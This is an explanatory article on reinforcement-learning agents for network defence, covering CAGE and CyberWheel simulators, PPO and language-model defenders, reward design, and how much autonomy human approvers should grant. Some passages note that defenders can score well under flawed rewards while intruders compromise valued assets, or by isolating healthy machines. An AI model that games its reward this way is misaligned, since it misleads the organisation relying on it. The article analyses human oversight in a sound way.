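# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for cyber defence and its adversarial robustness

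## Network defence as a task a machine can learn

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning for cyber defence, software learns by trial and error to defend a computer network while people teach it, share its decisions or supervise it. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent to choose the actions that raise its total reward over time. Here the agent is the defender, and it takes actions that security staff otherwise take by hand, such as examining a suspicious machine, killing a malicious process, setting up a decoy, or wiping and reinstalling a machine. Because a defender has an opponent, researchers study its adversarial robustness, meaning how well it performs when someone deliberately seeks the conditions in which it does worst. Almost all the evidence comes from simulated networks, and a smaller part comes from emulated ones, in which virtual machines run real software.

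### From foothold to damage

Suppose a factory's office computers, servers and production machines sit on three connected subnets (sections of a network), and an attacker gains control of one office computer when an employee opens a malicious attachment. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) starts its simulated intrusion here and divides the rest into five steps: the attacker lists the machines on the subnet, finds out which services one of them runs, exploits a weakness in a service, gains root access (full control of the machine) and disrupts the machine's work (called an "impact"). The target is a server on the production subnet, so the attacker has to repeat most of these steps on several machines to reach it.

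A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's network and respond to incidents. Its work changes with each stage of an attack. The foothold may raise an alert, and an analyst must decide whether it is real; *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes a SOC's alerts as mostly noise. Scanning leaves traces in the network logs, which the analyst can connect with the earlier alert. Once the attacker has exploited a second machine, the team tries to contain the intrusion by cutting the machine off, blocking traffic between subnets or killing the malicious process. If the attacker has root access, killing the process is no longer enough, so the team reinstalls the machine from a clean copy. After an impact, the team restores services.

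Taking a machine offline in response to an alert interrupts work, even if the alert was false. Responding late can allow more damage. On the eve of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, attackers released HermeticWiper, a program that deletes the software a computer needs in order to start. Engineers analysed it within hours, but the attackers were already inside the networks, and the program was still disabling computers at least a month later. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, use the case to distinguish detection, where most of the effort to apply AI had gone, from response, which people still chose and carried out. RL researchers hope to automate the response.

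### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

An agent needs very many attempts to learn, and most of the early ones go badly, so researchers train it in a "gym", a practice environment in software. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simulated gyms, where code represents machines and actions, from emulated ones, which are built from virtual machines. The most widely used simulator is CybORG, the basis of a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. The second, CAGE 2, opened for submissions on 1 April 2022, according to Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. It uses the factory layout described above, with a blue agent defending against a scripted red agent.

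The *state* is a complete description of the network at one moment: every machine's connections and running services, and wherever red has gained access. The *observation* is the part of the state that the defender sees. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) explains that in CAGE 2 the observation consists of two entries per machine. One records whether red has just scanned or exploited the machine, and the other records how far the machine appears to be compromised.

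An *action* is what the defender, blue, does in one time step. Blue has 145 actions, most of which pair a type of action with a machine. It can monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, place one of eight kinds of decoy, remove an intruder, restore a machine or do nothing. Remove fails if red has root access, but Restore still works. The *reward* is a number the simulator returns after each step. The *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into probabilities over the 145 actions.

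These pieces form a Markov decision process (MDP), which Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, write as (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and R the rewards. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum

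r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a common choice, a loss one hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same loss now. The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

A real defender never sees the full state, so the partially observable version, the POMDP, adds a set of possible observations, Ω, and a rule O that gives the probability of each one. Two states can produce the same observation but require different actions. For example, a machine that red never touched and a machine where red escaped detection both look clean. In principle the defender should weigh its whole history of observations, or keep a running estimate of how likely each state is. Many designs instead feed the policy the latest observation plus a fading record of old alerts. Modelling the partial observability explicitly can improve performance.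 *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025) builds a formal model of the scenario, and its learning method outperformed the top entry on the competition's leaderboard.

Simulator designers choose how much of the attacker's activity the defender sees. Oesch and colleagues point out that CybORG by default shows the defender (blue) every action the attacker (red) takes. When they substituted detection rates they considered realistic, such as 5% for a new session and 15% for a new process, the agent's performance changed markedly.

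P also simplifies the problem by combining the network's behaviour with the attacker's, which treats the attacker as a fixed part of the environment. This is harmless with CAGE 2's scripted opponents. B-line knows the layout and heads straight for the operational server, Meander explores one subnet after another, and Sleep does nothing. The assumption fails when an opponent studies the defender and changes its behaviour in response.

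### Two ways to learn a policy

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to estimate Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The network receives the observation and outputs one estimate per action, 145 of them in CAGE 2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to explore. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose that restoring a machine brings a reward of −1 and leads to a state whose best action has an estimated value of −4. With γ = 0.99, the target is −1 + 0.99 × (−4) = −4.96, so if the network had estimated −8, training raises the estimate. To keep estimation errors from reinforcing themselves, the algorithm learns from randomly drawn past steps instead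 of the latest run of similar ones, and it computes the target with an older copy of the network.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy itself. One network, the actor, outputs the action probabilities. A second, the critic, estimates the return to expect from the present situation. After a batch of play the algorithm compares how each action turned out with the critic's estimate. The difference is the advantage, A. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. The danger is that one lucky batch pushes the policy too far, so PPO limits each update. It takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the average of

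min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, the setting in *Ask the Expert* (2026), which tests PPO defenders on the first two CAGE challenges, a successful action that had a probability of 0.10 earns no extra credit for rising above 0.12 in that update.

PPO has become the usual choice for network defence, and the neural networks it trains are small. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, train an actor and a critic with two hidden layers of 256 units each for 500,000 steps. Such a policy has a fixed number of inputs per machine and one output per action, so adding a computer to the defended network means changing the policy's shape and training it again. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*,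 avoid this by converting the observation into a graph of machines and letting the policy choose among general actions such as "re-image the most compromised host".

### What the CAGE 2 reward counts

The simulator scores every step of CAGE 2 with one formula:

reward = −0.1 × (compromised hosts − 1) − compromised servers − 1 for a restore − 10 for an impact

"Compromised" here means that red has root access. The formula subtracts 1 from the number of hosts because red always holds one office computer that blue cannot clean. Suppose red has root access on three hosts and one server, and blue restores a machine in the same step. The penalties are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for the hosts, 1 for the server and 1 for the restore, so the reward is −2.2. If red also carries out an impact on the operational server, the reward falls to −12.2, compared with a best possible score of zero.

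These penalties imply a strategy. Restoring a server breaks even after one step, and restoring an ordinary host after ten, or sooner if red would have used that host to get further. One impact loses as many points as leaving a server under red's control for ten steps. The submitted agents learned to play this game well. Kiely and colleagues evaluated sixteen of them, and the best lost an average of between 16 and 17 points against Meander over 100 steps, less than the penalty for two impacts. This agent was hierarchical, with a selector that identified the attacking red agent and switched to a policy trained against it.

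The omissions are at least as important. The defender loses no points when an intruder has only ordinary user rights, or when an intruder steals or alters data. Of the three classic security goals, the formula therefore has no direct measure of confidentiality or integrity, and it captures availability only through restores and impacts. All servers carry the same penalty, whatever they hold. Analysing, removing and placing decoys carry no penalty, although they take people's time. Mujtaba and colleagues made the gap measurable by adding an authentication server, a database and a front-end server to the scenario and keeping all three out of the base reward. A defender can then score well while an intruder compromises the assets its owner cares about.

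### Larger networks: CAGE 4 and CyberWheel

CAGE 4, from 2024, replaces the single defender with five. Four each guard one subnet of up to 16 machines, and the fifth guards three such subnets at headquarters. Each defender receives alerts only from its own segment, some of them false, and can send the others eight bits per step. Red, the attacker, starts in an undefended contractor network. Simulated employees, called green agents, do their work and occasionally fall for a phishing message, which gives red a second way in.

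Actions take longer than in CAGE 2. A restore occupies an agent for five steps, a removal for three and an analysis for two. The mission also has phases, and the most important zone changes between them. The reward function penalises the team when green agents lose work or cannot reach a service, and when red completes an impact.

Two defenders with published code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become the reference points. KEEP, which treats the network as a graph, has a published score of −193.68, and the hierarchical H-MARL Expert has one of −129.53. Rice and colleagues reproduced both results but also found defects in what the scores measure, and these defects matter for any ranking based on those scores.

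CyberWheel comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. According to Hicks and colleagues, its developers had tried to extend the CAGE 2 version of CybORG but ran into six problems, including a network layout that users could not reconfigure and a red agent that behaved unconvincingly. CyberWheel defines routers, subnets and machines in a text file, so researchers can build networks ranging from five machines, as in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), to more than a thousand. Observations come from simulated detection tools instead of the simulator's internal state, and CyberWheel also includes an emulator.

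### Policy networks and language models

The defenders described so far are all small policy networks. They start with no knowledge, take a vector of numbers as input and learn only from the gym they are trained in. Since 2025 researchers have also tested language-model agents, which receive the observation as text and reply with an action and often a reason. Both kinds can be trained with RL, since developers already use it to train language models and could train one further on defence tasks. The difference is that language models start with general knowledge. Hicks and colleagues consider it an advantage that policy networks do not depend on prior human understanding, because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when they set a system up. The argument for language models is that their general knowledge of attacks should carry over to an unfamiliar network.

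The early result heavily favoured the policy networks. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested policy networks and language models in CAGE 4 against several red strategies. A team of five KEEP-based agents averaged −493, and a team of five agents running GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547. The RL team was also about 104 times faster. Against one attacker, the language models scored worse than no defence, and their stated reasons included plain errors, such as attributing a message to the wrong agent. But the comparison was uneven, because the policy networks had trained on the reward used for scoring, while the language models' prompt never mentioned a reward. GPT-4o-mini was also a small, cheap model even then, and each experiment ran for only two episodes.

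*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, October 2026) reversed the order. It split the defence in CyberWheel between a planner, which picks a subnet every five steps, and an executor, which places a decoy there, isolates a machine or does nothing. It filled each role with either a PPO policy, trained separately for each network size, or a language model with no extra training. Each cell below gives the percentage of steps on which the attacker took over another machine, followed by the percentage on which it achieved an impact.

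| Planner and executor | 15 hosts | 100 hosts | 1,010 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO for both | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B plans, PPO executes | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |

The larger Llama model almost completely stopped the attacker at every network size, but only when it chose the individual actions as well as the plan. When it only planned, it left the smallest network much worse off. The 3-billion-parameter model was no better than PPO on most measures, so language models can't be ranked as a single group. Security training did not guarantee good results either. A 70-billion-parameter model specialised in cybersecurity did well on 15 hosts, but on 1,010 hosts it let the attacker achieve an impact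 on 11.60% of steps.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the test used one random seed, twenty episodes per configuration and a scripted attacker. PPO's performance also declined on networks it had trained on, which suggests that it was not trained well enough there, so a better-trained policy might narrow the gap somewhat. The published measures count the attacker's successes and failures but not the healthy machines that the defender cut off, so a defender that isolates machines too readily could score very well.

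The slowness of language models is less of a disadvantage than the factor of 104 suggests. In *PocketAgents* (2026), language-model defenders faced an emulated attack on a small company network and contained it at the first machine in 13 of 18 trials. They blocked it 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt. That may be fast enough for an intrusion that needs minutes to spread, but far too slow for one that destroys data immediately. The experiment did not include a policy network for comparison.

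On this evidence, a capable language model is the better first choice for an unfamiliar computer network, and a policy network is better for a fixed task where milliseconds or computing costs matter. The language models in these tests are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results probably understate what language models can do. The two approaches can also be combined, as in *Ask the Expert*, where a language model gives advice through the reward while a PPO network learns to act.

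### What exists outside the simulator

The most informative test beyond simulation compared learned agents with people. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) built a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated office workers and ran an automated attacker against it for two hours at a time. The defender could isolate machines or switch them off, and was penalised for both the damage from the attack and the disruption from its own measures. The RL agents had trained in a simulator but had to handle alerts from a real monitoring system.

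With office traffic present, the best RL agent had an average cost of 8,597 against an attacker that explored widely and 5,812 against one that took a direct route. A simple rule that reacted to every alert had average costs of 12,157 and 9,525, while five people with experience in log analysis averaged 2,875 and 2,956. The people did better because they recognised false alarms. False alarms also explain the difference between the two RL agents, since the better one was trained on alerts with a 1% error rate, while the other was trained on clean alerts and did worse than the simple rule. Against the direct attacker, doing nothing had a cost of only 2,883, because this attacker took few valuable machines and switching machines off added a lot to the cost. Five people are a small sample, but the gap is wide, and Nyberg and colleagues call their own approach far from practical for a real organisation.

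Other projects have moved agents closer to real systems, but not onto systems in daily use. Hicks and colleagues report that a British defence programme had some success transferring an agent from a simulator to a testbed of virtual machines and hardware, after considerable engineering work. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) trains its defender directly on an emulated company network with real software and vulnerabilities. The paper calls this an "operational network" but explains that the term does not mean a production network with real users and attackers.

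In 2023, Lohn and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use and expected the technology to take years. A year later, Oesch and colleagues still found none in practice. As of November 2026, the best available statement comes from Rice and colleagues, who know of no defender in production whose response policy came from RL, though a vendor could have one that it has not described publicly.

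Production systems already respond to attacks automatically using playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears, without anyone approving the individual case. A learned defender would replace these rules with a policy that selects a response based on the situation. CSET's edition of the 2023 report defines the eventual goal as protection "without direct human tasking", with people as coaches, examiners and auditors, but most of the experts consulted for it thought partial autonomy would have to come first.

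## What it means to have a human in the loop

"Human in the loop" covers three jobs. A person may teach the agent while it trains, approve or take over its individual decisions, or set its goals and limits. One person can do all three, but each gives a different kind of control at a different time.

### Teaching, approving and setting limits

A human teacher changes what the agent learns. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods: rating the agent's behaviour, advising it on actions, stating preferences between actions and demonstrating the task. For example, if the agent reinstalls a healthy server during training, an analyst might mark the action as bad. That mark can influence thousands of later decisions, but it doesn't let the analyst control any particular decision once the agent is running.

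An approver controls individual actions. For example, the agent proposes isolating a server, then waits for the analyst to agree or choose a different action. Instead of asking every time, the agent can follow a fixed rule about which actions need approval, or learn which cases to hand over to the analyst (deferral). The analyst's decisions change the agent's policy only if developers use them for training, which makes the approver a teacher as well.

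A person can set an agent's goals and limits in advance. Booker and Musman (2020), in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*, ask users for their preferences about costs, benefits and risks, and a planning program then works out the responses by itself. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) gives its CAGE 4 defenders budgets of 50 restores per episode and 10 restores or removals without clear evidence of an intruder. These numbers are stress tests for the simulator, and a real organisation would set its own based on its service commitments, change-approval rules and number of analysts.

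Somebody has to keep such settings up to date. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 core functions of a SOC and proposes supervising and configuring the agents as a thirtieth.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in the loop* if their input changes what the agent learns or determines whether it acts. A human is *on the loop* if the agent acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Under full autonomy the human is *out of the loop*, meaning nobody can stop an individual action, though people may audit it later.

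If the analyst on the night shift falls asleep, an agent with a human in the loop waits for approval, and the attack may spread. An agent with a human on the loop acts without approval, and any mistake it makes goes uncorrected until the analyst wakes up. A human can set the goals under any of these arrangements, since even a fully autonomous agent has goals that somebody gave it.

Published definitions disagree about whether people who shape an agent's training are in the loop. Retzlaff and colleagues consider RL "fundamentally" a human-in-the-loop method, even when the finished agent works alone, because people define the problem, write the reward and decide whether to deploy the result. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose definitions appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*, reserves the term for the ability to intervene in every decision cycle, which it thinks is often neither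 possible nor desirable. It counts intervention during design, such as writing the reward, as *on* the loop. The group uses "human in command" for someone who oversees the whole system and decides when to use it, and this term comes closest to the job of setting goals and limits.

### Scales of autonomy for a SOC

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to security work.

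| Level | What the agent does | What the analyst does | Human's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Reads logs, blocks addresses and isolates machines by hand | No agent |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and recommends steps | Makes every decision | In the loop |
| 2 | Starts routine responses, but waits before isolating a critical server | Approves or rejects | In the loop |
| 3 | Removes phishing emails and isolates infected machines | Supervises, and handles uncertain or new cases | On the loop |
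| 4 | Handles incidents from detection to recovery | Audits and sets policy | Out of the loop |

The last column follows the paper's descriptions of the levels rather than its labels, because the paper labels level 3 "human-in-the-loop" but describes the analysts as on the loop. The learned defenders in the CAGE challenges act at level 4 inside their simulators, since nobody approves or supervises their moves. Playbooks operate at about level 3 for the attacks their rules cover.

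Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for how much autonomy to allow:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

Complexity, risk and trust run from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. Trust depends on how well the agent explains itself, how it has performed and how uncertain it is. For a difficult and dangerous task, with complexity and risk both at 0.8, both weights at 0.5 and trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.6, the top of level 2. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.92, which is level 4, although the task is just as dangerous. With trust at 1, risk no longer affects the result. The formula is better for showing which factors matter than for setting permissions.

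The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an open-source framework that aims for level 4 on its scale, with a human still supervising the AI's choices. At level 4 on Mohsin and colleagues' scale, people mostly audit. Using another scale, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that 47 offensive systems clustered at level 3 and mostly ran without human approval, while 35 defensive systems were spread over levels 0 to 2, with only a few at level 3. One likely reason for the difference is that attackers suffer less from their agents' mistakes.

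A single level is also too coarse for a whole system, since even the level 2 example above treats an ordinary computer differently from a critical server. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) assigns autonomy to types of action instead. An agent may give advice freely, and it may take actions such as quarantining one machine if the organisation can undo them within a set time. High-impact actions, such as revoking credentials, need formal authorisation and independent testing beforehand, and the most sensitive ones need two people's approval.

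### Hard cases

An analyst who approves 500 actions an hour has an average of 7.2 seconds for each. The analyst is formally in the loop, since no action goes ahead without their approval, but they have control only if they can tell a bad proposal from a good one in that time. Kang and colleagues do not count a dashboard as oversight unless a qualified person can understand an action and override it before a deadline. They would estimate the probability of a timely override from response logs and tests of the override channel.

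Human review raises a problem of independence as well as speed. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. He proposes a measure for pairs of AI systems that would also work here. It divides the rate at which the reviewer misses the agent's own errors by the rate at which they miss errors planted by someone else. A ratio above 1 means that reviewer and agent tend to fail on the same cases. If the analyst lets nearly all the errors through, the agent is effectively autonomous and the review only delays its actions by seven seconds.

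An agent that acts first and lets a person reverse the action has a human on the loop. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) puts this arrangement on the same level as prior approval. This grouping hides the harm that can occur before the reversal. In a hypothetical case from Kang and colleagues, an agent sees a server renaming files in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming is part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service. The example passes their checks for human override and rollback, but the outage still happens because nobody gave the agent the migration schedule. Some actions are also less reversible than they look. Reconnecting an isolated machine is easy, but reinstalling one erases any work that wasn't backed up.

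Someone may write the reward and then leave. They were in the loop during training, and Retzlaff and colleagues would say that this makes the method human-in-the-loop permanently. But if nobody takes over, the running agent is fully autonomous. The CAGE 2 reward, for instance, has no penalty for stolen data. If a company trained a defender on it and later began to store customer records, someone still involved would have to notice the gap and retrain the agent. It is clearer to say whether a person is in the learning loop or the decision loop, and whether they are still there.

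### The argument for removing approval

The argument for letting the agent act alone has three premises: attacks move faster than people can approve a response, delay is harmful, and the agent is accurate enough. Booker and Musman, of the MITRE Corporation, rely mainly on the first. They argue that attacks can happen too fast for a human in the loop, and sometimes even for one on the loop, so people should give their preferences beforehand.

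Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded for four years until March 2025, had the most ambitious stated aim. Frazer-Nash, the company that led the work on defence concepts, describes the goal in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* as "Full Auto" cyber defence for military platforms. It says this is needed because the Ministry of Defence cannot expand its human defences enough to match the volume and complexity of attacks. This argument would hold even if attacks were slow. It is strongest for a ship or vehicle with no cyber specialist on board, where the alternative to an automatic response may be no response. The newsletter also reports a more modest use for the work in the programme's last year, when several concepts were ready to support human defenders.

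Figures on attack speed come largely from security companies, which have an interest in selling faster responses. According to CyberScoop (2026), CrowdStrike found that financially motivated attackers took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from their first foothold to other systems. The fastest case in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) took 27 seconds. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), written for the security firm ReliaQuest, reports a fastest case of 4 minutes. No approval process can reliably stop an attack that spreads in 27 seconds. Twenty-nine minutes is enough if an analyst sees the alert at once, but alerts often wait in a queue. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), the median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert, and 8.9 minutes with automatic containment.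 The first premise therefore holds for the fastest attacks and for overstretched teams, but not in general.

The harm from delay varies just as much. Waiting for approval is disastrous when a program is already wiping disks. But in the trial by Nyberg and colleagues, doing nothing against the direct attacker led to about half as much harm as the best RL agent's response.

The argument for letting a model act without a human is weakest on accuracy. The simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* used a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases over two days. The system immediately isolated the machine or account if the model was at least 80% confident that an alert was malicious, closed alerts the model judged benign, and sent the rest to a person. This cut human reviews from 76 a day to 6, but the number of attacks contained fell from 32 to 17, partly because the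 model had closed alerts about real attacks. The system also took 16 actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an incident. A team could let the model isolate machines but not close alerts, which would keep much of the speed but save analysts less time.

Agents can be accurate enough for some tasks. Ghanem cites the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. But a team can test a patch before releasing it, while isolating a live server takes effect immediately.

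### What approval protects

Someone who approves an isolation can stop a wrongful shutdown, often because they know something the agent doesn't. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations. According to the survey, analysts can judge context and recognise threats unlike those in the agent's training data. The people who beat the agents in Nyberg and colleagues' trial had a similar advantage.

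Organisations can supply some of the missing context. Kang and colleagues would connect the agent to the schedule of planned changes and limit it to giving advice whenever that information is missing or out of date. Other context, such as a phone call from an engineer about to do something unusual, is harder to supply. The objection is therefore strong today but should weaken as agents gain access to more of what analysts know.

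Kang and colleagues note that responsibility for a wrongful shutdown could fall on the organisation that deployed the agent, the SOC supervisor, the AI vendor, the supplier of the playbook or the cloud provider. They want a tamper-evident record of every automatic action, including the version of the model that chose it. Ghanem argues that current governance rules do not let people delegate accountability to a machine, and that people must also keep authority over the system's objectives and the power to halt it. Military rules on autonomous weapons do not necessarily apply to cyber defence agents, since the US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons excludes cyberspace capabilities.

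Neither Ghanem's argument nor Kang and colleagues' requires a person to approve every action. The analyst with 500 approvals an hour would be blamed for mistakes without having had a real chance to prevent them. A named person who sets the limits, a reliable record and a working off switch provide better accountability. The two camps are closer than they may appear, because Booker and Musman keep people in charge of preferences and Ghanem accepts that some systems should run unsupervised. They now disagree mostly about which actions an agent may take without approval.

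### A break-even rule

A simple calculation helps to settle this for a given action. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the loss from waiting for approval if it is, and *C* the cost of isolating a machine wrongly. Assume for now that the approver is slow but always right. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × L, and acting immediately has one of (1 − p) × C. The agent should act without approval when

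p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (L + C).

If L is 10 and C is 30, the agent should act without asking only when p exceeds 0.75. At p = 0.8, the expected harm is 8 from waiting and 6 from acting, so the agent should act. At p = 0.7, the figures are 7 and 9, so it should ask. L is only the extra damage done during the delay, so a faster approver reduces L and strengthens the case for asking.

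| Situation | L | C | Act without approval if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Faster approver halves the loss from waiting | 5 | 30 | 0.86 |
| Action is quick to reverse | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Machine runs a critical service | 10 | 100 | 0.91 |

Reversibility has a large effect because it reduces C. *Optimal Attack against Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2017) found the same pattern in industrial control. The operator could set a low threshold for acting when the automatic correction was accurate, because a false alarm then did little harm, but had to set a high one when the correction was inaccurate. Small harms still add up if an agent makes many mistakes, which is a reason to combine the rule with a budget for wrongful actions.

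The rule also needs an accurate value of p. In the simulation with the language model, 14 of the 16 daily actions were justified, or 88%, which is well above 0.75. A stricter policy, which required 95% confidence, took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. It took 2 fewer actions a day, with 0.7 fewer wrongful ones, so only about 65% of the less confident actions were justified. With L at 10 and C at 30, the agent should have asked about those, even though its stated confidence was at least 80%. The counts are small, but they show why a team should check accuracy near the threshold as well as overall.

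Real approvers make mistakes. Suppose the approver rejects 10% of justified isolations, each time letting an attack continue, for a loss of 100, and approves 20% of unjustified ones. If the threat is real, asking has an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. If it isn't, asking has an expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6, compared with 30 for acting immediately. The agent should act without asking when 19p > 24(1 − p), where p is the probability that the threat is real, so the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.56. Both kinds of error lower the threshold, as does counting the analyst's time.

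If the approver accepts everything, the threshold falls to zero, because asking adds a delay and prevents nothing. The agent still shouldn't act on every alert. If p is 0.1, isolating the machine has an expected loss of 0.9 × 30 = 27, while ignoring the alert has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10. An organisation with such an approver would do better to limit what the agent may propose, or to give the approver fewer cases and more time for each.

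## How people shape what the agent learns

People can influence what an agent learns in five ways: by writing its reward, demonstrating the task, rating its actions, comparing pairs of behaviours, and correcting it while it acts. Each method gives the learning algorithm a different kind of data and makes different demands on experts' time.

| Channel | What the software records | How the record enters training | Experts' time |
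|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | A formula that scores each step | Defines the return that training maximises | Mostly before training, plus revisions |
| Demonstrations | What the expert saw and did at each step | Makes the expert's actions more probable | Whole incidents, from start to finish |
| Ratings | A good or bad mark for an action | Adds to the reward or replaces it | Seconds per mark, but many marks |
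| Comparisons | Which of two behaviours is better | Trains a model that predicts the reward | Two recordings to watch per answer |
| Corrections | The situation and the expert's replacement action | Works like a demonstration, but where the agent went wrong | Constant watching, occasional action |

### Writing the reward

Once an expert writes a reward function, it can score millions of training steps without further help. It fails when its values create trade-offs that nobody intended. Yawning Titan, a graph-based network simulator, subtracts 10 points when the defender isolates a machine and 1 point when it restores one, so isolating one machine carries the same penalty as restoring ten. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found no clear justification for these values.

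Rewards like this are *dense*, meaning they combine many penalties and bonuses and give the agent a score at almost every step. A *sparse* reward depends on one or two conditions, such as whether the whole network is clean. Bates and colleagues trained defenders with both kinds in two simulators. In Yawning Titan, they arranged 2 to 50 machines in a line, against an attacker whose attacks never failed. The defender could scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. They also used MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2, with the B-line attacker.

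Each reward has its own scale, so they compared the defenders by counting compromised machines. For each step they used the higher of two counts, one taken during the step and one at its end, because red can compromise a machine and blue can restore it before the simulator calculates the reward. They ran each training set-up 25 times and tested every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the results for PPO.

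| Reward per step | Yawning Titan: compromised machines | MiniCAGE: compromised machines | MiniCAGE: worst 5% of episodes | MiniCAGE: impacts per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive: +1 if the network is clean | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse negative: −1 if every machine is compromised | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |
| Both of these | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| Dense: −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
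| Complex dense: penalties for actions as well | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |

The rules differ slightly in MiniCAGE, where the positive reward accounts for the office computer that red always holds, the negative reward penalises an impact on the operational server, and the complex dense reward is the standard CAGE 2 formula.

In Yawning Titan, rewarding the defender for a clean network worked much better than a dense reward, both on average and in the worst episodes. On the 50-machine network, when the attacker moved first, all 25 training runs with either clean-network reward found the best possible policy, and no run with a dense reward did. Every defender did worse when the turn order was random. In that setting, with 50 machines, an average of 18 machines were compromised under the combined sparse reward and 31 under the complex dense reward.

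Sparse rewards often slow learning because the agent rarely meets the condition for receiving them. But a network defender starts each episode with a clean or nearly clean network, so it earns a sparse positive reward from the beginning. With a sparse negative reward, the defender has less to learn from as it improves, because disasters become rarer.

In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward did slightly better on average than the standard reward, but its worst episodes were worse, and red achieved about nine times as many impacts. However, red gained root access to the operational server only 0.33 times per episode, compared with 8.12 under the standard reward, and most of its remaining access was to office computers. Which defender is safer depends on whether its owner worries more about a single successful impact or a long intrusion on important machines.

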